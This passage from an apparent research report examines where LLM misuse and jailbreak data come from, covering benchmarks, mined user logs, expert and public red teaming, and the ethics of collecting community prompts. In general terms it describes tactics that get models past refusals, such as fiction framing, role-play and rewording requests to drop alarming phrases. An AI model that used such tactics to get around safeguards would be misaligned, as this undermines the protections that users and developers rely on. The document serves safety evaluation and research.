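Forum members say that a jailbreak lasts a few days or a week, and nearly all of JailbreakHub's popular templates had stopped working by November 2023. Yet a detector trained on one month's jailbreaks still caught most of those that appeared nine months later. Both findings can be true because new prompts can reuse old tactics. If the bookshop blocks requests for plays about librarians, the customer can ask for a film about a barman who has read the novel. Her new prompt shares few words with the old one, but it still relies on fiction and is neither longer nor more complicated.

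Suppose, as an invented example, that half of all working prompts fail each week, while half of all families of tactics fall out of use every two years. After 13 weeks, only about one prompt in 8,000 would still work, but 92% of the families would still be in use. A 13-week-old collection of prompts would therefore be almost useless for testing whether current jailbreaks get through, but still quite good as a list of tactics to defend against.

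### How often to collect again

Anyone who wants prompts that still work has to collect them within days. For training a detector, collecting them once a month seems a reasonable default, because monthly retraining did as well as weekly in the one study that compared them over most of a year. That study used prompts from 2023 and partly simulated their use, so a developer should check the interval by testing the current detector on each new batch before training on it. If the detector misses many more jailbreaks than it did the month before, the interval is too long.

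A list of tactic families probably needs a full review only once or twice a year, plus an extra review whenever many prompts in a batch fit no known family.

There is much less evidence on how fast goals change. The Grok craze shows that a new feature can create a huge amount of one kind of misuse within days. Researchers who want to measure how common each goal is should therefore collect data after major product launches as well as on a schedule. Each round should cover many days, because a single day may be unusual.

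Researchers also need to look for new sites each time they collect data. If they also keep watching the old ones, they can compare the same sites over time, and a sudden drop in activity on one site will prompt them to find out where its members went. When a site closes, they should record its later figures as missing rather than zero.

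## Community prompts compared with expert and synthetic tests

Nobody has yet measured how closely community-mined, expert and synthetic prompts each match the real distribution of misuse attempts, because the logs that might reveal that distribution are mostly private. Several teams have made narrower comparisons, which show what each kind of prompt is useful for.

### Benchmarks and ordinary chat

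*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) compares two widely used benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M. It measures similarity once by shared words and once with a model that compares meanings. Benchmark prompts scored about three times as high against each other (0.18 and 0.19) as against the real queries (0.057 and 0.055).

Kaur warns that this shows only how far the benchmarks are from ordinary use, not that they are unrealistic. The real queries are mostly everyday questions, so a set of attacks should differ from them and could still be close to real attacks. Any collection on one subject also looks uniform beside general traffic. A thousand recipes, even perfectly realistic ones, resemble each other more than they resemble a thousand random web searches.

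Kaur would need a large public collection of real attacks to settle the matter, but knows of none, and thinks building one is more urgent than enlarging the existing benchmarks. The flagged messages in the same logs would have been a closer substitute than ordinary queries, though the classifier that flagged them could not detect fraud or hacking.

Another of Kaur's results is harder to explain away. By two measures of the distance between whole collections, AdvBench and HarmBench are about as far from each other (0.014 to 0.022) as from the real queries (0.014 to 0.020). If both closely matched real attacks, they would also closely match each other, so at least one of them probably doesn't closely match real attacks, though nobody can say which.

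### What a clean result proves

Even a test that matched real attacks perfectly could be too small to detect rare harmful answers. Kaur calculates that a model that answers all 520 AdvBench prompts safely could still answer up to 0.57% of such requests harmfully, or about one in 174, at 95% confidence. A model with a true rate of 0.1% would have a 59.4% chance (0.999⁵²⁰) of answering all 520 prompts safely.

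A tester needs 2,995 prompts to have less than a 5% chance of missing a failure that occurs once in 1,000 prompts. The number rises to 29,956 for a failure rate of one in 10,000. It is only 299 for a rate of one in 100, so AdvBench is large enough to detect common failures.

These sums treat every prompt as a separate trial, but many prompts are variations on each other. If prompts come in families of *m*, and answers within a family have a correlation of ρ, then *n* prompts are worth roughly

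*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With families of ten and a correlation of 0.1, AdvBench's 520 prompts are worth about 274. Tests that put many questions into a few dozen community templates, as Shen and colleagues' did, have the same weakness.

*Intent Laundering* (Golchin and Wetter, 2026) measured how repetitive AdvBench and HarmBench are. More than 45% of AdvBench's prompts are nearly identical to another prompt in the set. With a looser definition of similarity, only about 11% have no close match, compared with nearly 94% in a set of school maths problems of the same size. HarmBench is much less repetitive, with 16% duplicates by the looser definition, though a comparable maths set has only 3.5%. A tester who sees a model refuse one AdvBench prompt can therefore often predict how it will respond to several others.

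### Requests that sound like crimes

Golchin and Wetter also found that the benchmarks overuse alarming phrases such as "without getting caught". When they reworded the requests to remove these phrases but keep the intent, models that had refused the great majority of the originals complied with most of the new versions. So these benchmarks seem partly to measure whether a model recognises alarming words.

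Golchin and Wetter go further and say that real attackers rarely write so openly. They started from a definition in earlier research, in which a real attack hides its purpose, is carefully made and differs from everyday prompts. A blunt request from a curious teenager wouldn't meet this definition, although it is a misuse attempt. They didn't collect real attacks to check their claim.

Some people make blunt requests, like the Grok users who asked for a bikini. Others disguise what they want. A third group, such as romance scammers asking for a warm reply, makes requests that look harmless without any disguise. A realistic test set needs all three kinds of request in the right proportions, but neither the benchmarks nor the rewritten prompts can supply those proportions.

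Public prompts may also be easier to block because developers have already seen them. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) tested safety filters on 1,300 published prompts and 145 written for the study. The filters did worse on the new ones. This may be because developers had trained the filters on the published prompts, or because the new prompts relied more on context and less on explicit wording. The comparison can't separate the two explanations.

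### Tactics mined from users' logs

*WildTeaming at Scale* dates from 2024, so its success rates are out of date, but it compared real users' prompts with prompts from several other sources. GPT-4 identified 105,438 uses of a tactic in 16,854 prompts from public logs, and software grouped these uses into 5,688 distinct tactics. The researchers then analysed the other prompts in the same way.

| Source | Prompts | Distinct tactics | Tactics per prompt |
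|---|---|---|---|
| Users' logs | 16,854 | 5,688 | 6.3 |
| Templates shared online, from Shen and colleagues | 666 | 510 | 6.6 |
| PAIR, in which a model writes and revises attacks | 400 | 162 | 4.6 |
| TAP, a similar automated method | 398 | 149 | 4.7 |
| PAP, which generates persuasive prompts | 398 | 118 | 3.9 |
| HH-RLHF, attacks by crowdworkers | 500 | 66 | 1.8 |

The logs yielded 11 times as many distinct tactics as the shared templates, but from 25 times as many prompts. A larger set of prompts nearly always contains more variety, so these totals don't prove that the logs are the richest source, which is how *WildTeaming at Scale* presents them. A fair test would compare equal numbers of prompts. The last column is less affected by the difference in size. By that measure, logs and shared templates are about level, automated methods come next, and the crowdworkers are far behind.

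The count of 5,688 tactics also depends on how finely the software divides them. The researchers listed 35 tactics when they read roughly 200 prompts themselves, and Inie and colleagues listed 35 techniques after 28 interviews. Many of the 5,688 are probably variations on a few dozen ideas.

Next, the researchers had a language model apply random selections of the mined tactics to 159 requests from HarmBench. They gave WildTeaming and PAIR 30 tries each per request and recorded how often each method found one, two, three, four and five clearly different, successful attacks. Against Vicuna-7B, a small open model, the average of those five rates was 88% for WildTeaming and 60% for PAIR. Against GPT-4, the averages were 60% for WildTeaming and 45% for PAIR.

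The paper's headline claim is that WildTeaming has an advantage of up to 4.6 times. That is close to its advantage over AutoDAN, another automated method, which almost never found a second distinct attack. WildTeaming's advantage over PAIR, the strongest rival, was between 1.1 and 1.5 times. The two methods were about equal at finding a single successful attack.

Real users' tactics therefore made the attacks more varied but not stronger. That variety is still valuable because a developer who blocks one attack wants to know about the next. Community prompts are also worth studying despite the 2% success rate in *PrompTrend*, since a failed attack can still show what people try. But WildTeaming's goals came from HarmBench, so its results can't show whether users' goals differ from those that test writers imagine.

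### Real prompts can still mislead

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), from OpenAI, is the most direct test of whether a sample needs the right proportions. The researchers took random ChatGPT conversations, removed the last answer and had a new model write a replacement. They counted the bad answers to predict how often the new model would answer badly, then checked the prediction after its release. For comparison, they used "Challenging Prompts", which also come from ChatGPT users but which OpenAI had selected because earlier models answered them badly.

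The comparison covered types of forbidden content, such as sexual content, whose frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5 after a release. Predictions based on the random conversations were right about whether the frequency would rise or fall 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the selected prompts, which is barely better than chance.

The gap most likely comes from how OpenAI selected the prompts, not from their realism, since both sets consisted of real prompts. A jailbreak forum resembles the set of challenging prompts, because its members are real users who post mainly what worked. Its prompts can be authentic and still be poor predictors of how a model will behave in normal use.

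Williams and colleagues measured how often models misbehave, not how often users attempt each kind of misuse. Their forecasts for GPT-5.4 were more accurate than the selected prompts in only six of nine categories, and overall were no more accurate than assuming no change from the previous model. The researchers also excluded temporary chats and users who don't let OpenAI train on their data, and someone planning a fraud may well choose one of those settings.

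An older public log can still be useful. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) repeated the exercise with about 100,000 WildChat conversations that were two to three years old. The predicted rates differed from the real ones by a factor of about three on average, and 95% were within a factor of 11. Errors for six kinds of agent-related failure were about 37 times as large as for the rest, because WildChat contains few conversations involving agents. For ordinary chat, the mix of requests seems to go out of date much more slowly than the wording of jailbreaks.

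A test can also use real conversations without reflecting how often each category of harm comes up. OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card* describes a test made from WildChat's most toxic conversations, with 200 for each category, so every category has equal weight.

### What generated prompts add

Developers can produce thousands of synthetic prompts at little cost, even about a category for which few real examples exist. These prompts can also be difficult for safety filters to catch. *NodeSyn* (2026) compared self-harm queries written by people, queries from a generic generator, and queries from its own generator, which gives them a more complex social structure. The queries from its own generator got past safety filters most often. That makes them useful for exposing failures, but a query may get past a filter because it is unlike anything a person would send.

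Generated attacks also tend to be repetitive. According to *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025), many automated attacks are "strong but narrow" because they search for one class of jailbreak. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) argues for tracking how varied the attacks are as well as how often they succeed.

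Whoever writes a test's instructions largely determines what it can find. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 exercises and methods, then ran 22,500 simulated attacks with the same attacking model but different instructions. Instructions with examples of harm led to more successful attacks, while instructions that defined the harm led to fewer. They conclude that the range of risks a test covers is "a design decision rather than a discovery". The attackers were simulated, so the size of the effect on human testers is unknown, but people given a list of risks will probably concentrate on it too.

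### What experts and public events add

Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*, explain that the company hires outside experts because they find new risks, stress-test safeguards, contribute specialist knowledge and are independent of the developer. For example, scientists tested how well OpenAI's o1 models could plan biology experiments. A forum post can show that somebody asked for a dangerous protocol, but it takes a biologist to judge whether the answer would work.

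Experts are especially useful when a product is too new for benchmarks. Experts testing GPT-4o's speech feature found that the model sometimes imitated the user's voice without being asked, and OpenAI then built safeguards and tests for this. For the image generator DALL-E 3, the company used testers' prompts as examples from which GPT-4 generated many more. A developer can thus turn one exercise into a test that it repeats for years at little expense. Ahmad and colleagues admit that the original exercise takes a lot of time and money, and that its findings may no longer apply once the model changes.

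Expert tests are hard to interpret statistically. In Kaur's view, an expert who sends a hundred messages, basing each on the last answer, has carried out one trial rather than a hundred. One trial can still be strong evidence. If an expert can break 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptably safe ones, failing to break a model lowers the odds that it is unsafe by a factor of nine. In Kaur's example, a benchmark that had to distinguish a failure rate of 0.1% from one of 0.05% would need about 4,400 answers without a failure to lower the odds as much.

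If the expert can also break 85% of the acceptably safe models, a failed attack lowers the odds that a model is unsafe by a factor of only 1.5. These numbers are invented, and real ones are scarce. A developer could replace the assumed 90% with a measured rate by having the expert attack a model known to be unsafe, but according to Kaur, hardly any laboratory publishes such a figure.

Public events use a crowd of testers instead of a few experts. At the hacking conference DEF CON in 2023, 2,244 people tested eight models over two and a half days and produced more than 17,000 conversations, according to the organisers' summary in OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024). The organisers chose the 21 topics, so the conversations can't show which goals people would have chosen themselves, but participants chose their own tactics. Role-play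 and requests for stories were among the most successful, and both are also common in community templates. Finding them in two such different settings is better evidence that they matter than finding them in only one.

Crowds tend to test risks where harmful answers are easy to get. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) found in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* that testers with little time kept returning to these risks, which could leave more complicated ones completely untested. Experts explored their chosen risks in more detail. The DEF CON organisers recommend using their data to find widespread problems rather than unlikely ones.

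Later red-teaming events have tried to fix particular weaknesses. CSET's *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* (2024) reports that DEF CON participants in 2024 tested a single model and had to show that a prompt was statistically likely to cause a bad answer. Singapore's government and the non-profit Humane Intelligence ran a challenge the same year because most red teaming had a Western focus, according to the University of Tokyo's *Event Report* (2024). Schwartz and colleagues expect the public to notice cultural and language failures that experts may not anticipate.

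### The sources side by side

The table gives an overall judgment for each source, since no study has scored them all on the same scale.

| Source | Realism | Common misuse | Rare, severe misuse | Freshness | Cost | Reproducibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Community posts | High for tactics, mixed for goals | Shows that it exists; shares unreliable | Poor | Very good with constant collection | Low to moderate | Good if researchers save the posts |
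| Random samples of logs | Highest, for one provider's users | Best | Poor unless the sample is huge | Good if the logs are recent | Low for the provider | Good for the provider, poor for outsiders |
| Expert red teaming | Depends on the experts' knowledge | Poor | Best | Can precede a product's release | High | Poor until developers turn it into fixed tests |
| Public events | Real tactics, assigned goals | Finds widespread failures; no shares | Poor | Good at the time, then dates | Moderate to high | Good if organisers release the data |
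| Synthetic prompts | Lowest, unless based on real prompts | Shares are the designer's choice | Fair, if experts name the risks | Depends on the examples used | Lowest | Best |

The cost column has the least evidence behind it. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues found that organisations usually disclosed what they paid crowds but not what experts cost them. Community posts are free to read, but removing duplicates, checking labels and tracking sites as they move takes a lot of work.

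On present evidence, online communities are a better guide than synthetic prompts to the tactics people really use, and they reveal goals that experts may overlook. But they don't reliably show how common each goal is. A random sample of a provider's logs is much better for that, provided the classifier recognises the misuse. For models that people run at home, researchers may have to rely on community posts instead.

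### When experts should come first

For the most serious misuse, expert tests provide better evidence than any record of past attempts. The people most capable of causing great harm have good reason not to post, and Hughes and colleagues could learn little about professional groups from open forums. Logs also provide little evidence about very rare events. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) states that a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations is unlikely to appear in a sample of a million, and that red teaming therefore remains necessary.

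A second problem is that community prompts can't show how people misuse a feature that doesn't exist yet. It is also too late for a developer to act once attempts to build a weapon are common enough to count. An expert can work out what a model makes possible that earlier ones didn't, and test that before anyone else has access.

Both arguments are convincing, but they don't justify ignoring online communities. People have often tried to misuse older tools in the same way they later misuse a new feature, and left a record of it. When the usual tool was Photoshop, people were already asking on message boards for fake sexual pictures of women they knew, so anyone who had read those boards could have predicted that some users would ask an image generator for the same thing. Experts who know what people already want can concentrate on how a new model changes people's chances of getting it.

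Experts can't easily tell when they are wrong about how people would try to misuse AI. If they invent an unlikely route to a weapon, they have no stream of real attempts to check it against. Developers can at least give the same question to several independent teams. If the teams come up with very different routes, the list of routes is probably incomplete.

### Combining the sources

A sensible design uses observed requests to estimate how common each kind of misuse is and has experts write the severe cases. Suppose the online bookshop wants to test a new version of its chatbot. It draws a random sample of 2,000 forbidden requests from its logs, including direct ones. Nearly all of the 2,000 are for the endings of novels. It also pays specialists to write 400 requests designed to extract other customers' payment details. It then runs both sets on the old and new versions.

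| Test set | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 observed requests | 60 answered (3.0%) | 30 answered (1.5%) |
| 400 expert requests | 40 answered (10.0%) | 60 answered (15.0%) |
| Both together | 100 answered (4.2%) | 90 answered (3.8%) |

The combined rate has improved, although the chatbot now gives away payment details 50% more often. The 3.8% depends on how many requests the shop happened to buy from the specialists, so it isn't an estimate of anything. If the two rows are reported separately, the shop can use the first to estimate roughly what share of real forbidden requests will succeed. The second shows a serious weakness, but the shop can't use it to predict how often anyone will exploit that weakness. The shop should set a limit for each row and refuse to release a version that fails either.

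Research datasets often mix sources in this way. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) combines 69,454 harmful requests from 13 public sets and puts them into community templates, including those of Shen and colleagues. WildJailbreak, the synthetic set from the WildTeaming project, supplies 70% of the requests, so the shares of fraud, violence and other goals mostly reflect how that one team generated its data. The combined set may still work well for training a detector.

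Ming and colleagues offer a better model for reporting because they tested Sangfor's filter separately on new threats from live traffic, attacks they had reproduced, and public benchmarks. They also excluded the examples used to generate training data before drawing the test sets from live traffic, so the filter couldn't score well by having seen the test examples in training.

In such a design, a developer uses community posts to choose which families of tactics to test the observed requests with, to inform experts of new goals, and to replace logs where none exist. Where posts replace logs, the developer should calculate the results under several plausible guesses about who posts and publish the range. Synthetic prompts can then add different wordings and languages, as long as the developer keeps the observed shares when calculating the overall rate.

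The developer should label each prompt with its date and the sources of its goal and tactic. Otherwise, readers could mistake a request that GPT-4 invented and a tester placed in a Reddit template for something a Reddit user wanted. The developer should also publish the number of independent trials behind each result. With no failures in 520 prompts, it can report a failure rate below 0.57% for requests like those in the test, but it should make no claim about kinds of misuse that the test left out.

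## Ethical and legal limits on collecting from communities

Posts on message boards may be the only record of some kinds of misuse, but the people who wrote them never agreed to take part in a study, and neither did the people in the pictures they share. Researchers who collect this material have duties to both groups, to the colleagues who view it, and to the public, whom the results could help or harm. These duties also limit the evidence, because a researcher who rightly stays out of a private group does not learn what its members ask for.

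### Research without consent

Researchers in computer security often start from *The Menlo Report* (Dittrich, Kenneally and colleagues, 2012), a set of guidelines funded by the US Department of Homeland Security. It adapts the Belmont Report, a 1979 guide to medical and behavioural research, whose three principles are respect for persons, beneficence (weighing harms against benefits) and justice in choosing whom to study. *The Menlo Report* adds a fourth principle, respect for law and the public interest.

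Respect for persons normally means asking for consent. Under US rules, an ethics board can waive consent if the study poses no more than minimal risk, the waiver doesn't harm anyone's rights or welfare, the research couldn't practicably be done without it, and the researchers inform people afterwards where appropriate. According to *The Menlo Report*, studies of crime often involve covert work, so researchers fairly often ask to skip both consent and the later notice.

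A study of a cybercrime forum easily meets the condition that getting consent be impracticable. Researchers could not get permission from everyone who posted under invented names in 97,895 threads, and the few who agreed would be an unrepresentative sample. Minimal risk is harder to show, because a member might be seriously harmed if the police or a rival identified them from a published paper. The case for waiving consent therefore depends largely on how the researchers handle the posts after collecting them.

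Hughes and colleagues report that the British Society of Criminology's guidance does not require researchers to get consent in online communities that anyone can read, particularly if they study collective patterns rather than individuals. The Association of Internet Researchers asks its members to decide case by case, and to take more care with more vulnerable people.

Other researchers don't accept that posting in public amounts to permission. The British Sociological Association's *Researching Online Forums* describes their view that nobody should collect forum messages without first asking the author, because the public knows so little about such research. Someone who posts a jailbreak for other enthusiasts probably doesn't expect a company to put it in a benchmark.

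It isn't always clear what counts as public. *Internet-mediated research*, guidance from Britain's national research funder, UKRI, treats information as in the public domain if it appears in spaces that are "intentionally public". A Discord group that anyone can find in a directory but must join to read is a borderline case. Some members of the Discord groups in JailbreakHub had asked others not to share prompts on public platforms, but anyone can now download prompts collected from those groups.

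The weight given to such an objection should depend on what the person stands to lose. The bookshop customer who posted her play about a librarian might be annoyed if a researcher's benchmark led the shop to block the trick, but she has no strong claim to keep it working. She would have a stronger objection if the researcher also published her username, and her other posts under that name mentioned her home town and the sexual stories she had asked a chatbot to write. Collecting prompts without consent is much easier to defend if the researcher separates them from the people who wrote them.

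Pickering, Roth and Webber describe a conflict in which society tends to see offenders as justifiable targets for research, while research ethics requires respect for the rights and expectations of every participant. Conway (2021), in *Online Extremism and Terrorism Research Ethics*, maintains that researchers who study hostile communities still have duties to the people they study. Researchers also have a practical reason to protect everyone, because they can't tell who is an offender. Many people on cybercrime forums are only curious or chatting.

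### What the research teams did

| Study | Approval by an ethics board | Who processed the data | What other researchers can get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybercrime forums, Hughes and colleagues | Yes | The team, on its own server | The dataset, under licence |
| Grok on X, Fontana and colleagues | Yes | The team, on its own machines | Overall results and the instructions given to the AI model |
| 4chan board, Cui and colleagues | Not mentioned | The team and outside AI services | Code, and anonymised metadata on request |

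The Cambridge researchers took the most care to protect posters. They named no forums, did not try to identify anyone, and altered every quotation so that nobody could find its author with a search engine. As a result, readers can't check the quotations or judge whether the unnamed forums are typical. Academics can do both if they sign a licence agreement with the university, but a journalist or a forum member who thinks the study is wrong cannot.

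Keeping the data on their own server probably also limited the researchers' choice of AI model. The small model they used got nearly all of the finer labels wrong. A larger commercial model might have done better, but they would have had to send a company tens of thousands of discussions by people who might face prosecution.

Fontana and colleagues removed usernames before storing the Grok conversations, and they published no images or raw conversations. They say they describe requests only in general terms because details could show people what works. However, they also published short summaries of individual requests that Grok fulfilled and the names of the most frequent targets. The summaries are probably too ordinary to teach anyone much. The names seem unnecessary, since the researchers could have shown that targets came from many countries and professions without again linking particular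 people to sexual fakes.

The 4chan study has a more serious problem. Cui and colleagues state in their ethics section that they restricted all data to the research team and shared nothing with external parties. But their methods section describes sending images, including at least 15,902 sexual ones, to a commercial service run by Hive AI, which estimated whether AI had made them. The researchers then used Google's Gemini to judge whether the people shown were celebrities, and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini to decide which posts were requests.

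Perhaps the researchers meant only that they had not given the dataset to other researchers. A woman whose fake nude picture went to two companies could still reasonably say that the researchers had shared it. The paper doesn't state whether the companies kept the images or on what terms they received them.

Using Gemini made the estimated share of private individuals much more reliable. It matched human labels on 88% of test images, compared with 68% for a classifier trained on a fixed set of famous faces. Another option was to run a large open model on the team's own machines, as Fontana and colleagues did during roughly the same period. That model labeled people's public roles correctly only 52% of the time, though it had to choose among more categories and could not search the web. A team that wants both privacy and accuracy may have to label more pictures by hand, which means more people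 would see them.

### People in the pictures

Rules about consent mostly concern the people whom researchers study. *The Menlo Report* adds that research can harm people who aren't its subjects, such as victims of computer crime. In a study of fake sexual images, the person depicted has more to lose than the person who requested the image, and has usually had no say.

Asking the woman in a fake picture for permission could make things worse. The researchers would first have to identify her, perhaps by searching for her face, and then tell her that the picture exists. *The Menlo Report* discusses a similar argument about studies that send people deceptive emails, which is that learning about the researchers' deception might hurt people more than a real attack would. The argument is weaker here, because a woman who knows about the picture can try to have it removed.

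Researchers could instead report the picture to the platform without contacting her, but this may achieve little. Fontana and colleagues cite a 2024 audit of X in which reports of non-consensual nudity led to no removals in three weeks, while copyright complaints quickly got images removed. The audit predates the TAKE IT DOWN Act, so reports may work better now.

Data protection law also treats posters and victims differently. The Grok team works in the Netherlands and the 4chan team in Germany, so European Union rules apply to both. These rules cover usernames traceable to a person and give extra protection to information about sex lives and political opinions. They can allow research without consent if there are safeguards, and they make an exception for sensitive information that people have plainly made public about themselves. This exception may cover a man who announces his own sexual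 interests on a forum, but it can't cover the colleague whose photograph he posts.

### Pictures that researchers may not keep

Possessing sexual images of children is a crime in the United States, Britain and many other countries, and researchers can't assume that a scientific purpose protects them. Anyone who saves large numbers of pictures from an imageboard or an image generator risks saving some of these. Cui and colleagues cite an estimate that Grok generated 23,000 sexualised images of children in eleven days in the winter of 2025–26. That is about one in 200 of the images it posted on X in that time, so a researcher who saved 10,000 at random would have had about 50 on average. Some of the 50 might have been legal, but the researcher would have had to look at them to find out.

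The ethics sections of the Grok and 4chan papers don't cover what the researchers would do if they found an illegal image. They should have had a plan before they started collecting. Software can compare each file with lists of known illegal images before saving it, but those lists won't include an image that an AI system has just made. Saving only the text of posts is safer and still lets researchers count requests, but they can't see what the systems produced. They must still know how to report an apparent crime.

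As a result, ordinary collections contain very little evidence about one of the most serious kinds of misuse. In the selection formula, the law pushes the chance of entering the sample towards zero, and no reweighting can correct for that. Hughes and colleagues cite research which found that people in child abuse communities adapt AI models for their own purposes and to get round restrictions. Developers should not assume this misuse is rare because it is absent from a public dataset. They need to learn about it from the police and from organisations with legal authority to examine the images.

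### Harm to the people who read the posts

Even legal material can distress the people who have to read it. The Cambridge and 4chan teams both gave researchers access to mental health support, and members of the 4chan team could take a break at any time. Hughes and colleagues also considered the risk that forum members might harass them or their universities. Conway argues that research ethics, which grew out of medicine, focuses on protecting subjects and puts too little emphasis on researchers' own safety.

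Protecting researchers can make the results less certain. To limit exposure to the pictures, Fontana and colleagues had one person check all 2,643 conversations that their software had flagged. When three of them labelled a sample of 200, they agreed in most cases but sometimes disagreed, for example about whether a picture was intimate or showed a real person. A different person might therefore have confirmed somewhat more or fewer than 1,526 cases. The researchers don't estimate how much the count might change, because doing so would have exposed more people to the pictures.

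### Breaking a platform's rules

Platforms can forbid data collection. Fontana and colleagues acknowledge that their ten accounts probably broke X's rules. In late 2025 they had applied for access under the EU's Digital Services Act, which lets researchers request public data from large platforms to study systemic risks, but X had declined. The accounts only read what any logged-in user could see, and the team limited them to about 3,000 requests a day in total to avoid burdening the site.

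The case for breaking a platform's rules to collect public posts is strong. If a company could veto research by refusing access, nobody outside it could measure the harm its product does. The researchers had also tried the official route first. But people with worse motives can copy public posts too, and a platform has to protect its users from them. A researcher who breaks the rules should therefore be able to show, as this team could, that the question was important, that the platform had refused access, and that there was no less intrusive way to answer the question.

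Approval by an ethics board doesn't guarantee that collecting data is legal. *The Menlo Report* warns that researchers may still be liable after a board has waived consent, because laws on privacy and access to computers have their own requirements. Boards also often lack the technical knowledge to notice when a dataset is risky. Teams that can't accept the legal risk may turn to sites that are easier to copy from. Published research will then cover 4chan, which doesn't require a login, in more depth than platforms where far more people use AI.

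### Stolen data and private groups

Researchers can sometimes read private messages by using a forum database that somebody else has stolen and published. In these messages, members may discuss jobs, customers and methods that they would never mention in public.

*Is it ethical to use hacked data in scientific research?* (2021) argues that being lawful isn't enough to make research ethical. Its example is the dating site Ashley Madison, whose leaked records several researchers have studied. Using such data seems lawful at first sight, because the researchers took no part in the theft and the files were already public. *Ethical conundrums* (2025) concludes from a study of far-right extremism that researchers can use hacked data ethically under certain circumstances, provided they re-examine the problems as the work goes on.

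*Ethical issues in research using datasets of illicit origin* (Thomas, Pastrana and colleagues, 2017) reviewed more than 20 papers that used such data. It found that the papers dealt with ethical issues inconsistently and sometimes not at all, and that existing guidance didn't cover every problem the researchers had faced.

A leaked database would be most valuable to research on AI misuse as a check on public posts. A team could count how often members mentioned fraud in public and in private, publish only the two percentages, and delete the messages. This would be a rare way to measure selection bias directly, but the result would cover only one forum, of the kind that gets hacked.

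A researcher could also join a closed group under a false name, but this would deceive its members, who may expect a newcomer to contribute something. Sharing a jailbreak to gain their trust would help them misuse AI. Even asking questions could change what people post. On the 4chan board, requests for sexual pictures peaked when the most active provider opened a new thread, so a researcher who posed as a provider to collect requests would probably cause some of them.

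Payment has the same effect. Suppose members of a group post 100 jailbreaks a week, and a researcher starts paying $20 for each new one that works. If this raises the weekly total to 400, three quarters of the sample exists only because of the payment. The extra prompts may be very useful for finding weaknesses, which is why companies run bug bounties, but they don't show what people do when nobody pays them. Buying criminal products also gives criminals money, sometimes with nothing in return, as when researchers paid for WormGPT.

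Staying out of closed groups is usually right, but it means that nearly all the research covers people who post openly. *The Menlo Report* treats it as unjust to study a group merely because it is convenient. Doing so also skews the sample towards hobbyists and away from the professionals who could do more harm.

### Open or restricted release

After collecting prompts, researchers have to decide who else may see them. The JailbreakHub prompts are free to download, so anyone can check how the researchers sorted them, group them differently, or test a new model on them. But people who want to misuse a chatbot can download them too. According to *The Menlo Report*, the balance of benefit and harm depends on timing, because attackers may exploit a published weakness before anyone can fix it.

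Waiting to release a dataset removes much of this risk for commercial chatbots. Security researchers usually keep a weakness confidential for about 90 days after reporting it. Forum members say that public jailbreaks last a few days or a week, so most would be useless to an attacker after a similar delay. Waiting doesn't help with models that people run on their own computers, where old prompts keep working. It also doesn't protect people whose sexual deepfakes are in the dataset, since a later release would still harm them.

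Once prompts are openly released, developers may also train on them, either deliberately or because the prompts end up in data copied from the web. A model may then refuse the published wordings but accept new ones that use the same tactics. One remedy is to publish only part of the collection. Suppose researchers have 1,000 prompts, publish 500 chosen at random and keep the rest private. If a new model answers 10 of the public prompts and 50 of the private ones, chance is very unlikely to explain the gap. The developer has probably trained on the public prompts, so the private half gives a better estimate of how often the model answers prompts of this kind.

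The private prompts don't stay private for long, though. To test a commercial model, the researchers have to send them to its provider, which can log them and use them in training. Each private set is therefore good for only a few tests unless the provider agrees not to store it. Steady collection from communities supplies new prompts to replace those that providers have already received.

For most collections, the best compromise is probably to publish the counts and the method immediately, release old prompts without usernames, and offer recent ones under licence. Researchers should not release sexual images of real people at all. Cui and colleagues withheld such images and offer other researchers anonymised data about them instead.

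### A safe harbour for testers

Testing the prompts can also break an AI company's rules. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) compared seven companies' policies and found that leading companies' terms of service prohibited most independent research into sensitive flaws. They knew of researchers who had lost accounts at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney while doing public-interest research.

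The fear of losing an account influences what researchers test. Longpre and colleagues report, based on informal discussions with other researchers, that researchers have an incentive to choose milder attacks and to use text rather than images. Many also prefer models they can download, since no company can suspend their access. Published tests may therefore underrepresent the most serious requests and the models whose makers enforce their rules most strictly. The discussions could not include people who had avoided such research altogether because of the rules, so the effect may be larger than Longpre and colleagues realised.

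Their proposal has two parts. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would promise not to sue researchers who acted in good faith, reported flaws promptly and respected other people's privacy. Under a technical safe harbour, it would also try not to suspend these researchers' accounts. Universities or other independent bodies could approve researchers in advance, or the company could offer a fair appeal after a suspension.

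Anyone caught misusing a company's model could claim to be a researcher. Longpre and colleagues reply that the legal protection would cover only people who could show afterwards that they had followed the rules, and that the company would not be the sole judge of this. That works well for lawsuits but less well for decisions about blocking accounts, which the company must make long before a court could examine the person's conduct. Approving researchers in advance solves that problem for people at universities, but not for the hobbyists who find many of the jailbreaks.

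The proposal is also limited for the worst material, because a company can promise not to sue but can't stop the state from prosecuting. Asking an image generator for certain pictures can be a crime even as a test, so governments would have to provide protection from prosecution.

More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter supporting the proposal, according to Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*. After reading a draft, OpenAI extended its existing safe harbour to academic research on model safety, though the exact scope of that protection remained unclear. In July 2023, leading companies promised the White House that they would encourage outsiders to find and report problems, but almost a year later the Federation of American Scientists judged that few had kept the promise.

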